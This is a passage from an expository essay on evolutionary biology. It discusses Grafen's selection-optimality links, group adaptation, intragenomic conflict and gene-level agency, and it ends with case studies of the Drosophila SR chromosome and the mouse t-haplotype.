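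They explain why hypothetical genes must count by describing a population in which animals with two copies of allele A die, animals with two copies of B die, and those with one of each survive. The animals differ in fitness, but the survivors all pass on A and B equally, so no gene changes in frequency if the animals are otherwise identical. If only existing genes counted, there would be no scope for selection despite the differences in fitness, and Grafen's link between the two would be false. The link holds under his definition because a hypothetical gene found mainly in the survivors would increase in frequency.

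Okasha and Paternotte prove that, on Grafen's definition, the links hold for groups if and only if all the members of each group have equal fitness. Clonal groups can fail this condition because genetically identical animals can still differ in fitness, for instance when some receive more help. If the definition counts only existing genes, clonal groups satisfy all the links, provided that a group's fitness depends only on its genes. Groups with repressed competition can then fail to satisfy them, because such groups can differ in fitness without any gene changing, much as in the example of A and B. Okasha and Paternotte do not choose between the definitions.

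They also question why Gardner and Grafen count it against repressed competition that the right variants may not come together in one group. Grafen's proof for individuals assumes that mutation can produce any available phenotype, even one that needs several mutations at once. If that assumption is acceptable for an animal, they see no reason in principle to reject it for a group.

Another worry is that the links can hold by accident. The biologist George Williams distinguished a herd of fast deer from a herd that is itself fast, meaning one that evolved to run well as a herd. Clonal aphids that ignore one another could satisfy every link even though none of their traits evolved to benefit the group. Okasha and Paternotte propose testing for this by imagining that genetic differences are introduced into the group. If the members' fitnesses then diverge because of their own genes, they were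 equal before only because the members were alike. If the fitnesses stay equal, some mechanism must be keeping them equal.

### Whether selection maximizes fitness in general

In the example of alleles A and B, Grafen's links for individuals all hold on his definition, yet the population stays permanently far from the optimum. When two survivors mate, a quarter of their young inherit two copies of A and a quarter inherit two copies of B, so half of the young die. This happens in every generation, and selection does not change it unless a suitable mutation arises.

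In their 2014 paper *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, Okasha and Paternotte are sympathetic to Grafen's aim of making the idea of design precise, but they doubt that the links justify field biologists' working assumption that organisms will behave adaptively. They suggest treating the links as axioms that specify what a quantity must do to count as fitness. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha's 2018 book finds no general proof that selection maximizes fitness, because models of fitness maximization, including Grafen's, rely on restrictive assumptions.

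Grafen and Gardner could accept much of this, since they distinguish having a purpose from achieving it. Still, suppressed conflict may not be enough to justify treating a group as a maximizer. It removes selection within the group, but other obstacles, such as the way two alleles combine in a body, may remain.

### Colonies with castes

Gardner and Grafen's groups have interchangeable members, but the insect colonies that biologists first called "superorganisms" are divided into queens and workers. In *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, Twyman and Gardner (2025) model colonies with one queen and workers that never reproduce. Only the queen's offspring count towards the next generation, so selection cannot occur within the colony.

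They find that all six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine the colony's phenotype. When the queen has full control, the workers are in effect an extension of her body. When the workers have some control, selection can improve their contribution only if they are related to the queen, because their genes reach the next generation only as copies in her. If they are unrelated to her, the link between group fitness and gene frequency still holds, but trivially, because selection has no way to favour the workers' genes.

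A colony's workers need not be close relatives for it to stay unified. Colonies of this type seem to have evolved only where queens mated with a single male, which made the workers closely related. But once the workers are sterile, lower relatedness no longer threatens the colony's unity, and mating with more males may let a queen produce a larger workforce. Twyman and Gardner's result therefore helps explain why some queens later evolved to mate with several males.

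Twyman and Gardner avoid the problem of assembling the right variants by introducing a complete group with a better phenotype, as if it had migrated from elsewhere. They suggest that the same approach might fully justify Gardner and Grafen's groups with repressed competition. It makes the missing links provable but doesn't explain how the first such group came together.

Few real colonies fit the model. Twyman and Gardner report complete monopolies by a single queen only in some stingless bees and some ants. In many ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay eggs that develop into males, and many ant colonies have several queens. Either condition would bring back selection within the colony and break all six links. The model also leaves out sex, and even sterile workers may favour a different sex ratio than the queen does.

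The authors also apply their result to animal bodies. A skin cell, like a sterile worker, leaves no descendants in the next generation, so copies of its genes can be passed on only through the animal's sperm or eggs. This explains why most of an animal's cells gain nothing by competing with one another. It does not address competition between the two copies of a gene in the cells that make the sperm or eggs, where drive occurs.

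### The organism as a group of genes

Gardner and Grafen give fair meiosis and policing by honeybee workers as examples of repressed competition. Okasha and Paternotte also say that fair meiosis represses competition between the genes in a genome and is the reason two of Grafen's links hold for individuals.

Price's equation makes the comparison precise. At a given place on a chromosome, an animal can be treated as a group of two gene copies. The driver in the earlier example reaches 90 per cent of its carriers' offspring and reduces the number of those offspring by 30 per cent. If 10 animals in 100 have one copy of it, the driver makes up 10 of the 200 gene copies, or 5 per cent. If an ordinary animal passes on two copies in total, a carrier passes on 1.4, of which 1.26 are the driver. The next generation therefore has 12.6 copies of the driver out of 194, or 6.5 per cent.

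Selection between bodies contributes −0.014 to this change, because carriers reproduce less well, and selection within bodies contributes +0.029. With fair meiosis, the within-body contribution would be zero and the driver would decline, as expected from the animals' fitness. The signs are the reverse of those for the altruists, but in both cases the fitness of the larger unit leads to the wrong prediction because its parts reproduce unequally.

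The possibility of competition matters as well as its actual occurrence. Once a driver has spread to every animal, no copies are competing, but the harm remains, and an ordinary allele reintroduced into the population would reach only 10 per cent of its carriers' offspring and be lost. To pass Okasha and Paternotte's test, transmission must stay equal when the two copies differ, as it does under fair meiosis. In these animals, transmission is equal only because the copies are alike.

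This use of Price's equation is arithmetic and applies to any population with two levels. The further conclusion that fair meiosis makes the whole organism a single maximizer is an inference from Gardner and Grafen's theorem. Their model describes groups of individuals that all inherit their genes in the same way. A genome also includes sex chromosomes and mitochondria, which reach the next generation by different routes, and fair meiosis does not align the mitochondria with the nucleus. The groups in their model also compete for the same places in the next generation, whereas genes at different positions on the chromosomes do not replace one another.

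The model also assumes that groups do not interact, apart from a limit on total numbers that affects them all equally. But organisms do interact, often with relatives, and genes that are transmitted equally through an animal's own offspring are not always equally likely to be present in its relatives. If two half-siblings share only a mother, a gene copy that one inherited from her has an even chance of being in the other, while a copy from its father normally has none. Even if meiosis were perfectly fair in both animals, selection could still favour different amounts of help between them, depending on whether the maternal or paternal copy controlled the behaviour.

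## The view that genes are the agents and the organism is a compromise

If selection can favour different amounts of help to a half-sibling depending on which copy of a gene controls the behaviour, no single amount is best for all the animal's genes. One response is to treat each gene as an agent with its own goal, and the animal's behaviour as a compromise among the genes.

Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) is the best-known case for treating genes as the agents. Sexual reproduction breaks up every animal's combination of genes, but copies of a single gene can persist for thousands of generations. Dawkins argued that adaptations ultimately benefit the genes that persist in this way, and that bodies are only the vehicles that carry them. His approach explains both sharp eyesight and sperm-killing, since each multiplies the genes responsible for it, though only eyesight helps the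 animal.

Haig extended this reasoning to maternally and paternally inherited genes, which he described as having different interests. Gardner points out that this claim only makes sense for physical pieces of DNA. An allele exists in many bodies at once and came from the mother in some and the father in others, so only a particular copy has a parent of origin. In *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, Gardner and Úbeda (2017) therefore define a gene as a "physical scrap of nucleic acid", whereas Dawkins's selfish gene consists of all the copies of an allele.

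The change weakens one argument for treating genes as agents. A physical piece of DNA doesn't last for thousands of generations, so Dawkins's point about persistence supports treating alleles, but not individual copies, as agents. Gardner compares a gene copy to a miniature organism with descendants and relatives. Selection can even favour a gene copy that reduces its own transmission, if copies in relatives gain enough. The case for treating gene copies as agents then depends mainly on what biologists can predict by doing so.

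### When two genes conflict

Gardner and Úbeda imagine that one gene has complete control of a trait and work out which value of the trait would maximize that gene's inclusive fitness. They then do the same for another gene in the same body. If H_a(π) is the inclusive fitness of gene a when the trait has the value π, and π*_a is the value that makes H_a as large as possible, then genes a and b conflict when

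π*_a ≠ π*_b

To find the best value, they ask how a change in the trait would affect each gene:

ΔH_a = Σ Δα_aj r_aj

The sum runs over every individual j that the change affects, including the gene's carrier. Δα_aj is the change's expected effect on j's reproduction, and r_aj is gene a's relatedness to j. Selection on gene a favours the change if the total is positive. Two genes conflict over the change if one has a positive total and the other a negative one. They don't conflict if the change benefits both, even if it benefits one greatly and the other slightly.

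Earlier definitions of intragenomic conflict left out some accepted examples or included too much. In 1981 Leda Cosmides and John Tooby divided the genome into sets of genes with different patterns of inheritance. Their division covers conflict between mitochondria and ordinary chromosomes, but not conflict between the maternal and paternal copies of an ordinary gene, which follow the same rules of transmission. Grafen's 2006 treatment assumed fair transmission and so left out drive.

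Okasha's own definition, in a 2006 book, tied conflict to selection among the genes within an organism. When meiosis is fair, that part of selection is zero in Price's equation, so the definition also excludes conflict between maternal and paternal copies of a gene that differ only in their relatedness to the animal's kin.

The widely used definition that Laurence Hurst and colleagues gave in 1996 has the opposite fault. It counts two genes as conflicting if the spread of one creates the conditions for the spread of another with the opposite effect. Suppose the best body length for a fish is 10 centimetres and the average is 8. A mutation that raises the length to 11 can spread because 11 is closer to 10 than 8 is. A mutation in another gene that shortens the fish by a centimetre can then spread too. The two mutations have opposite effects on length, but 10 centimetres is best for both genes.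 By Gardner and Úbeda's definition the genes are not in conflict, and selection is only adjusting the fish's length.

### Where genes came from, where they are going and which bodies they are in

The formula for ΔH_a contains only relatedness and expected effects on reproduction, so genes can conflict only if they differ in at least one of these. Gardner and Úbeda divide conflicts caused by differences in relatedness into two kinds. In an origin conflict, genes differ in relatedness to the carrier's non-descendant kin, such as siblings, because the genes may have come from different ancestors. In a destination conflict, genes differ in relatedness to the carrier's descendants, because they have different chances of being passed on to those descendants. A situation conflict arises when the same change has different expected effects on reproduction for different genes, for instance because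 one gene is found in females more often than another.

Gardner and Úbeda illustrate origin conflict with a male who can help his mother's other offspring. His mother mates with so many males that he and his siblings have different fathers. Helping reduces his own reproduction by C and increases theirs by B.

An ordinary gene in the male has an even chance of having come from his mother. If it did, a sibling has an even chance of having inherited a copy too. If it came from his father, the sibling has no copy by descent. The gene's relatedness to the sibling is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × 0, or 0.25. His X chromosome certainly came from his mother, so an X-linked gene has a relatedness of 0.5. Selection on a gene favours helping when C/B is less than the gene's relatedness, which is 0.25 for the ordinary gene and 0.5 for the X-linked gene.

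If the male gives up one offspring so that his siblings can raise five more, the ordinary gene gains 1.25 and the X-linked gene gains 2.5, while each loses 1, so selection on both favours helping. If the siblings can raise only three more, the gains are 0.75 and 1.5, and only selection on the X-linked gene favours helping. If they can raise only one and a half more, both gains are less than 1 and selection on neither gene favours helping. The two genes therefore conflict only when C/B is between 0.25 and 0.5, although their relatedness to the siblings always differs.

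| Source of conflict | Act | Ordinary gene: favoured if C/B is below | X-linked gene: favoured if C/B is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A male helps his mother's other offspring | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Destination | A male cares for his daughters | 1/2 | 1 |
| Situation | An animal grows an ornament that attracts mates only if it is male | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In the second row, a father passes an X-linked gene to every daughter but has only an even chance of passing an ordinary gene to each. In the third row, the ornament makes every animal more likely to be eaten, but only males gain extra matings from it. If the sexes are equally common, half of the copies of an ordinary gene are in males, compared with a third of the copies of an X-linked gene, because females have two X chromosomes and males have one. An X-linked gene for the ornament is therefore more often in females, where it raises the risk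 of being eaten without bringing extra matings.

Gardner and Úbeda describe this as a difference in how likely each gene "thinks" it is to be in a male, but the calculation needs only the proportion of copies in each sex. It assumes that the genes have the same effect in both sexes. If the genes were active only in males, selection would favour the ornament whenever B was greater than C, whichever chromosome they were on.

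Gardner and Úbeda classify known cases under the same scheme. Drive is a destination conflict, because a driver has a better chance than its counterpart of reaching the offspring. Genomic imprinting, in which a gene's activity depends on which parent it came from, can reflect an origin conflict. They count green beards, such as the allele that leads fire ant workers to behead queens, as situation conflicts. A green-beard allele and a gene elsewhere in the genome can differ in how often their carriers meet others with the relevant trait, so the same behaviour has different expected effects for each.

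### How an organism can be a compromise

In the half-sibling example, a maternal copy of an ordinary gene has a relatedness of 0.5 to the sibling and a paternal copy has a relatedness of 0. Their average is 0.25, the same as for a gene whose effects don't depend on which parent it came from. Gardner and Úbeda note that averaging in this way gives exactly the optimum for the individual's inclusive fitness. If the two sets of genes have equal influence, the animal will tend to help as much as it would if it had no internal conflict.

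This result challenges Okasha's claim that only genes with the same interests produce traits that serve one goal, since a balance between opposed genes could also produce such traits. But the balance may not last. If the maternal genes prevail, the male will sometimes help when doing so lowers his own inclusive fitness. Gardner and Úbeda add that opposed genes can become more and more active as each counters the other, which may leave the animal more vulnerable to harmful mutations.

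A biologist can therefore predict a trait correctly by treating the organism as an agent even though its genes conflict. The organism's goal explains why the trait has that value, but it does not explain which opposing gene effects produce the trait or what would happen if one set of genes lost its influence.

### Gardner's reply to Okasha

Gardner thinks it is enough that the concept of an agent yields testable predictions. He compares it to other useful fictions in science, such as models of rabbit populations that allow for fractions of a rabbit and sometimes use imaginary numbers. Nobody objects that these models are unrealistic. He adds that people solve many problems more easily when they can think about agents with goals, so biologists who think this way are more likely to notice important effects.

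Gardner also thinks Okasha misses the point of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Okasha warns that the theorem doesn't show that evolution produces perfect adaptation. Gardner replies that the theorem is valuable because it identifies the agent and its goal, and that for organisms that don't interact with relatives, the agent is the individual and the goal is its fitness.

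Two choices of agent can also give the same prediction. If a white blood cell engulfs a bacterium, a biologist can treat the cell as maximizing its inclusive fitness or the whole animal as responding to infection. Gardner regards both descriptions as valid because they predict the same thing. Okasha insists that some traits of clonal groups are adaptations of the individuals and not of the group. Gardner objects that the same trait is best for both.

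By this standard, whether the organism or its genes count as the agents matters scientifically only when the genes' optima differ. In practice this comes close to Okasha's position, since he also treats the organism as the agent when its genes have the same optimum and treats the genes as the agents when they don't. The two positions differ more in how they justify this procedure than in the procedure itself.

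But Gardner's standard is harder to meet when genes disagree. In the half-sibling example with a ratio of one third, selection favours helping for the X-linked genes and not helping for the ordinary genes. Whether or not the male helps, a biologist can say that the genes that benefit from his behaviour prevailed. Gardner and Úbeda acknowledge that their method, which gives each gene full control in turn, identifies conflicts but does not predict their outcome. Predicting the outcome requires a further model of how the genes share control.

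Even without such a model, the theory makes a testable prediction. Gardner and Úbeda expect ordinary genes that are not imprinted to have little scope for conflict with one another, whereas X-linked genes can be in origin, destination and situation conflicts with the rest of the genome at once. The X chromosome should therefore be a likely source of traits that harm the organism. Biologists testing this would need to rule out other ways the X might cause harm, such as males having no second X to mask a defective gene.

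### Whether a gene's unity is trivial

Robert Wilson complained that genes pass Okasha's test of unity too easily, and Gardner and Úbeda's theory shows why. Some genes benefit males and harm females, or the reverse. Gardner and Úbeda call this a "tension" within the gene rather than a conflict, because the gene's good and bad effects add up to a single inclusive fitness. A gene therefore has only one optimum, however varied its effects, and cannot be in conflict with itself.

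An organism has many genes, and what is optimal for one can differ from what is optimal for another. Learning that an organism's traits all serve one goal is therefore informative. Learning the same about a single gene's effects is not, because a gene contains no other genes whose optima could conflict with its own, so its unity shouldn't count in its favor when we compare it with an organism.

Gardner and Úbeda also allow a gene to be any length of DNA that can have some function. A long stretch might contain a transposable element, which can copy itself elsewhere in the genome and so gain copies at the expense of the rest of the stretch. A shorter piece is less likely to contain such a conflict. If unity were enough for agency, the best agents would be the smallest functional pieces of DNA, which do very little by themselves. The argument for treating genes as agents therefore has to rest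 on something other than unity.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test of whether a thing could maintain itself and reproduce if it were moved to a random position in its normal environment. Most animals would pass, and so would a beehive. A human gene generally would not, even if it stayed inside the nucleus, because the cell copies DNA only from certain starting points and an isolated gene usually lacks one. Autonomous retrotransposons would pass. These transposable elements encode the proteins needed to copy themselves into new places in the genome.

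A sperm-killing gene would presumably fail this test, although it is the kind of gene biologists most want to treat as an agent. But the test concerns which things are candidates for having goals of their own. Bourrat and Barron still allow biologists to describe ordinary genes as if they had goals, if the shorthand is useful. Such shorthand can also mislead. Biologists once described worker bees as serving their queen, and so overlooked how much the workers collectively control her.

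### The organism as an ecosystem

*Adaptation in the face of internal conflict* (Patten, Schenkel and Ågren, 2023) calls it "the paradox of the organism" that organisms seem to have a single purpose even though selfish genetic elements and cancer cells could undermine them from within. The publisher of *The Paradox of the Organism* (2025), a collection edited by Ågren and Patten, asks whether the organism is a cohesive agent or "itself an ecosystem", with its components in a continuous arms race.

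The philosopher Philippe Huneman, who wrote the collection's chapter on organisms as agents and as ecosystems, had earlier looked for a concept of an individual that would fit both organisms and ecosystems. In *Individuality as a Theoretical Scheme. II*, Huneman (2014) identifies individuals by the interactions among their parts. Roughly, parts form what he calls a weak individual if they affect one another much more than they affect things outside. A forest can meet this standard without having a goal. Its foxes and rabbits may keep each other's numbers fairly steady, although neither species evolved to do so for the good of the forest.

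Comparing the genes in a body to the species in a forest shows that an organism could hold together without being a single agent. But an animal's genes mostly depend on the same offspring, whereas a fox's offspring don't carry on the rabbit's line. Selection can therefore improve an eye or a heart that benefits nearly all of the animal's genes. The comparison fits transposable elements better, since they can multiply within the genome, and parasites better still.

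### Whether levels of selection can conflict

Gardner and Úbeda define conflict as a relation between two genes. Biologists also speak of conflict between levels of selection, as when selection among genes favours a driver and selection among organisms opposes it. Bourrat (2024) argues in *Independence and the Levels of Selection* that selection at one level can't be independent of selection at another in any strong sense. A group consists only of its members, so its properties can't change unless something about the members changes. He also defines fitness by long-term growth rather than the number of offspring in one generation. If groups have a maximum size, a type of member can keep multiplying only if groups that contain it multiply too.

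Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, apply this reasoning to the *Pseudomonas* experiments of Hammerschmidt and colleagues, in which groups of bacteria became better at persisting while the cells' measured fitness declined. The groups appeared to gain at the cells' expense because the experimenters had measured the groups over a whole life cycle and the cells over only part of one. Bourrat and colleagues show that the two fitnesses must be equal when calculated over equivalent periods, provided that the population reaches a stable distribution of group sizes.

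A driver that spreads despite harming its carriers also seems to succeed at the organism's expense, because in one generation each carrier has fewer young than a normal animal. Yet over several generations the carriers become more common along with the driver. Bourrat's argument suggests that the single-generation and multi-generation counts describe the same process, not two opposing forces.

That argument doesn't remove the conflict between genes. A gene on another chromosome loses copies when the driver reduces the number of offspring, so selection favours a suppressor there even while the driver spreads. But the argument does affect how to read the two parts of Price's equation. Bourrat uses small numerical examples to show that changing one member's trait generally changes the measured strength of selection at both levels. He proposes measuring each member's trait in isolation instead,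 and crediting the group only with the difference that being in a group makes. His example is woodlice, which dry out more slowly in clusters than alone. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for a gene, because traits such as eyesight and running speed don't exist in a gene outside a body.

According to Publishers Weekly's 2025 review of *The Paradox of the Organism*, one contributor regards conflict between levels as a metaphor and would treat selfish parts, such as cancers, as separate from the organism. Treating a parasite such as the liver fluke as separate seems reasonable. But if biologists did the same with every gene that works against the rest, organisms would be unified by definition, and they could no longer ask how unified a particular organism is.

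### A stronger notion of agency

Critics of biological agency sometimes mean a different idea. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) reject the view that all organisms have a capacity for self-determined, goal-directed activity that neither natural selection nor physical mechanisms can explain. They argue, for example, that saying an organism pursues the goal of healing its wounds doesn't help biologists predict when healing will fail. The science writer Philip Ball responded that their target was too broad.

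When Dawkins, Haig and Okasha speak of agents, they are describing what natural selection has produced, which is not the view that DiFrisco and Gawne attack. DiFrisco and Gawne accept such language if its users make clear that it is a metaphor. They mainly demand that biologists have evidence for a goal besides the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus*, for example, mate so intensely that they die soon after the breeding season, while males that researchers keep from mating live longer. To learn whether this behaviour serves the males' reproduction, biologists have to find out whether males that behave this way leave more offspring than males that don't, because watching the behaviour isn't enough.

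## Sex-ratio distortion and the mouse t-haplotype

For a few traits, biologists know which part of the genome is responsible and can count the copies it gains. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* father only daughters because they have a variant X chromosome called SR (for "sex ratio"). Some male house mice pass one variant of chromosome 17, the t-haplotype, to nearly all their pups. Both variants disable sperm that lack them, so both traits are hard to explain as serving the animal's own goal.

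### An X chromosome that yields only daughters

In an SR male, the Y chromosome fails to separate properly in the second division of meiosis, and the sperm that should have received it do not develop (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, *Ancient gene drives*, 2019). More than 95 per cent of the remaining sperm carry the SR chromosome, according to *Winter is coming*, a study of sperm competition in the same species. The rest carry neither an X nor a Y and produce sterile males. Females with one SR chromosome pass it to the usual half of their offspring.

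Hamilton explained in 1967 why a chromosome like this spreads. Biologists already had an argument for why most species have about as many males as females. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so if females outnumber males three to one, the average male has three times as many offspring as the average female. A gene that makes parents produce more sons then spreads until the numbers even out. Hamilton saw that this argument assumes sons and daughters are equally likely to inherit the gene. A male's sons don't inherit his X chromosome, so they pass on no copies of it, however many offspring they have.

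The speed of the spread is easy to work out while SR is rare. In a stable population, a pair has on average one son and one daughter who survive to breed. An ordinary male passes his X to the one daughter. If an SR male has as many offspring, he has two daughters, and both inherit SR. With F female and M male carriers in one generation, the next has

F′ = F/2 + 2M

M′ = F/2

and the number of carriers soon grows by about 28 per cent per generation. For an ordinary X, the first line would contain M instead of 2M, and the numbers would not grow. A Y chromosome that disabled X-bearing sperm would spread much faster, doubling in each generation, because it is always in a male.

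SR keeps spreading even when males are scarce, because the remaining males have more mates and an SR male still passes on his X twice as often as an ordinary male. The population may grow at first because more females lay eggs, but eventually many females find no mate. In *Does polyandry control population sex ratio via regulation of a selfish gene?*, Price, Bretman and colleagues (2014) cite laboratory populations that died out in as few as nine generations when the experimenters let each female mate only once.

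### Why SR has not taken over

In wild populations, however, about 30 per cent of the X chromosomes near the US-Mexico border are SR. The share falls towards the north, and SR is absent from Canada. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky documented this pattern from the 1930s to the 1950s, and it has hardly changed since.

In a related species, *Drosophila simulans*, suppressors have counteracted similar chromosomes. One driving X, called Paris, spread from south-east Africa as far as Egypt within about two decades and left populations with far too many females. Suppressors on the Y and the ordinary chromosomes followed within years and restored the sex ratio. The same species has another X-linked driver, *Dox*, and a suppressor that evolved from a copy of it. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues describe in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* how the copy produces small RNA molecules that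 silence the original.

Nobody has found a suppressor of SR, although researchers looked in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s. The species can evolve suppressors, since a subspecies in Colombia has completely suppressed a younger driver. In their 2019 review, Price and colleagues suggest that SR may have overcome a series of suppressors during its million-year history. Inversions, which are reversed stretches of chromosome, hold more than 2,100 of its genes together, so the changes that defeated each suppressor could have accumulated there. A new suppressor might have to counter all of them at once. But Price and colleagues also point out that those changes would have been useless once the old suppressors had disappeared, and it is unclear why they did not decay.

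Something else must be limiting SR, and the best candidate is polyandry, the mating of one female with several males. An SR male has enough sperm to fertilize a female's eggs if he is her only mate, but he does badly when his sperm compete with another male's. In the 2014 experiments, SR males that mated first fathered 23 per cent of the offspring when the rival came from Arizona and 6 per cent when he came from Montana. When they mated second, they fathered 53 and 31 per cent respectively.

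Price and colleagues also caught wild females at seven sites and used genetic markers to count the fathers of each brood. At the three Arizona sites, between 52 and 73 per cent of females had offspring by more than one male, compared with 92 per cent in Montana, and SR was rarer where broods had more fathers. Seven sites is a small sample, and Arizona and Montana differ in many other ways. But laboratory work supports the explanation that multiple mating keeps SR rare, since one extra mating per female was enough to stop it from spreading.

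### How the t-haplotype works

The t-haplotype is on an ordinary (non-sex) chromosome and does not affect the sex ratio. It is a block of about 40 million DNA letters, nearly half of chromosome 17. Geneticists long struggled to sequence it because it is full of repeats, closely resembles the normal version, and usually kills embryos that have two copies. In *Acquisition of ampliconic sequences marks a selfish mouse t-haplotype*, Swanepoel, Wang and colleagues avoided the last problem by growing stem cells from embryos with two copies. Their sequence confirmed four previously inferred inversions and revealed a fifth.

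Paired chromosomes normally exchange segments during meiosis, but the t-haplotype's inverted stretches rarely do so with a normal chromosome, so carriers usually pass on the whole block intact. Without the inversions, exchange would separate the genes that disable sperm from the gene that protects against them, and a chromosome with only the disabling genes would disable the sperm that carried it.

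Presgraves and colleagues describe the mechanism as a toxin and an antidote. At least four genes on the t-haplotype act early in sperm production, when their products can reach all the developing sperm. These products are thought to disturb SMOK, an enzyme that helps control the beating of the sperm's tail. The t-haplotype also encodes an altered version of SMOK, which becomes active later and stays mostly in the sperm that carry the t-haplotype, where it partly restores normal swimming. A carrier male makes equal numbers of sperm with and without the t-haplotype, but those without it swim badly. Between 90 and 99 per cent of his pups inherit the t-haplotype, depending on the variant and the rest of the genome.

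The new sequence also contains eight regions where the t-haplotype has gained extra copies of genes, many of them active in developing sperm. Swanepoel and colleagues deleted one region of 1.8 million DNA letters. Three males with the deletion passed the t-haplotype to 95.1 per cent of their pups, compared with 97.5 per cent for four closely related males without it. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, but it fits the view that many genes contribute to the drive.

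The t-haplotype bears on Robert Wilson's complaint that a gene meets Okasha's condition trivially. It contains many genes that could in principle work against one another, so its unity needs explaining, as an organism's does. Several of these genes have complementary functions because the inversions make them pass to the next generation together. The unity is incomplete, however. Mice with two copies die as embryos unless the copies are different variants, in which case they survive but the males are sterile. The harmful mutations probably accumulated because the inversions prevent the genetic exchange that would remove them, and they limit how far the t-haplotype can spread.

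### How many mice should carry it

Suppose that every embryo with two copies of the t-haplotype dies, that mating is random, and that carriers are otherwise as healthy and fertile as other mice. Let H be the share of adults that are carriers, and let m be the share of a carrier male's offspring that inherit the t-haplotype from him. Carrier females pass it to half of their eggs, so it is in a fraction mH of successful sperm and H/2 of eggs.

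The share of embryos with two copies is mH × H/2, or mH²/2, and these die. The share with exactly one copy is

mH(1 − H/2) + (1 − mH)H/2 = H(m + ½ − mH)

Dividing by the share of embryos that survive gives the carriers' share of the next generation:

H′ = H(m + ½ − mH) / (1 − mH²/2)

The share stops changing when H′ equals H, which requires H² − 2H + 2 − 1/m = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is

H = 1 − √((1 − m)/m)

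With m at 0.9, the square root is one third, so two thirds of adults should be carriers. At that frequency, a fifth of embryos die each generation. With m at 0.99, about 90 per cent of adults would be carriers and 40 per cent of embryos would die. If transmission were fair, m would be one half and the formula would give a carrier frequency of zero.

D. Bruck published a model with this result in 1957, and field measurements have contradicted it ever since. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011), in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, cite surveys in which the t-haplotype made up 5 to 15 per cent of the copies of this stretch of chromosome. Living mice have at most one copy of a lethal variant, so 10 to 30 per cent of mice were carriers. Biologists call the gap between the predicted and measured frequencies the t frequency paradox. Suppressors do not seem to explain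 it, because they appear to be rare or absent in wild mice.

### Multiple mating in a Zurich barn

The most detailed evidence comes from a 72-square-metre farm building near Zurich. In 2002, researchers released 12 wild mice there, four of which carried the t-haplotype, and left openings so that mice could come and go. In *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, Manser, König and Lindholm (2020) used DNA samples from pups born over four and a half years to identify their parents.

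Of 682 litters, 47 per cent had more than one father. The researchers put the rate of multiple mating at 61 per cent, allowing for females that mated with several males but had pups by only one. Carriers of the t-haplotype made up 11.8 per cent of 3,126 pups, far below the predicted two thirds. When males had no rivals for a litter, carriers and other males had similar reproductive success. The more rivals a male had, the fewer pups he fathered, and the drop was steeper for carriers.

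In earlier laboratory trials, a carrier competing with a normal male fathered only about 11 per cent of the pups. The t-haplotype therefore seems to damage the sperm that carry it as well as those that don't, which makes sense if the antidote works only partly. If it damaged only the sperm without it, the half of a carrier's sperm that have it would all work. If these made up 90 per cent of his working sperm, he would have about 56 per cent as many working sperm as a normal male and should father about 36 per cent of the pups.

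These figures are enough to estimate how much multiple mating would eliminate the t-haplotype. Let a share ψ of females mate with two males and the rest with one. While carriers are rare, a carrier male's rival is nearly always a normal male, so for each pup that a normal male fathers, the carrier fathers

1 − ψ + 2 × 0.113ψ

If carrier males pass the t-haplotype to 90 per cent of their offspring and carrier females to 50 per cent, the number of carriers changes by a factor of ½ + 0.9(1 − 0.774ψ). This factor falls below 1 when ψ exceeds about 57 per cent, close to the 58 per cent that Manser and colleagues obtained from their full model. The estimated ψ of 61 per cent is just above this limit, so the model predicts that the t-haplotype will die out in the barn, as it eventually did.

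Multiple mating probably explains only part of the decline. At 61 per cent, the same arithmetic predicts that carriers decline by 2 or 3 per cent per generation when rare, and by about 8 per cent when nearly half the mice are carriers. But the t-haplotype fell from 24 per cent of copies among the first 50 adults to under 5 per cent by mid-2008, only seven or eight generations later. Chance has large effects in a population that small, and the true rate of multiple mating may have been higher than the estimate. Carriers may also have left the barn more often than other mice.

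Multiple mating by females can hold back the t-haplotype even if it did not evolve as a defence against it. A carrier female who mates only with a carrier male loses about 40 per cent of her litter, so she would benefit from a second mate. But the 2020 study found almost no inherited variation in multiple mating and no sign that selection was increasing it. Females mated with more males when the barn was crowded, probably because they met more males.

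### Do carriers leave home more often?

Carriers seem to emigrate more often. In *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system*, Runge and Lindholm (2021) summarize their earlier field study of the same population. At average density, young carriers of both sexes were 48 per cent more likely to emigrate than other young mice, and the difference was larger when the barn was crowded.

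To test this under controlled conditions, they put 136 young descendants of the barn mice into outdoor enclosures of 7 square metres. Half the mice were carriers, and each enclosure held either eight or 16. A mouse could leave only by swimming across a water barrier. Twenty-four mice left, 16 of them carriers. At both densities, a quarter of the carriers left, compared with 20 per cent of the other mice at low density and 8 per cent at high density. The overall effect of carrying the t-haplotype only just reached statistical significance, and the apparent effect of crowding did not.

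Runge, Kokko and Lindholm (2022) asked in *Selfish migrants* whether selection could have produced such a difference. They simulated 49 patches with room for about 50 mice each, and let genes for leaving home evolve separately on the t-haplotype and on the normal chromosome. In the model, 30% of the mice that left died on the way, females mated with more males in crowded patches, and embryos with two copies of the t-haplotype died.

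On average, carriers evolved to be 7 percentage points more likely to leave than other mice. When the response could depend on density, the difference was 9 points in sparse patches and 14 in crowded ones. All three estimates had wide uncertainty ranges that included zero. When the researchers removed multiple mating and let half of the embryos with two copies survive, the average difference reversed, though the uncertainty range was again wide. This suggests that carriers evolve to leave because of the t-haplotype's disadvantages. A carrier that leaves may reach a place with less sperm competition or fewer carriers to mate with.

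### Whether the gene manipulates the mouse

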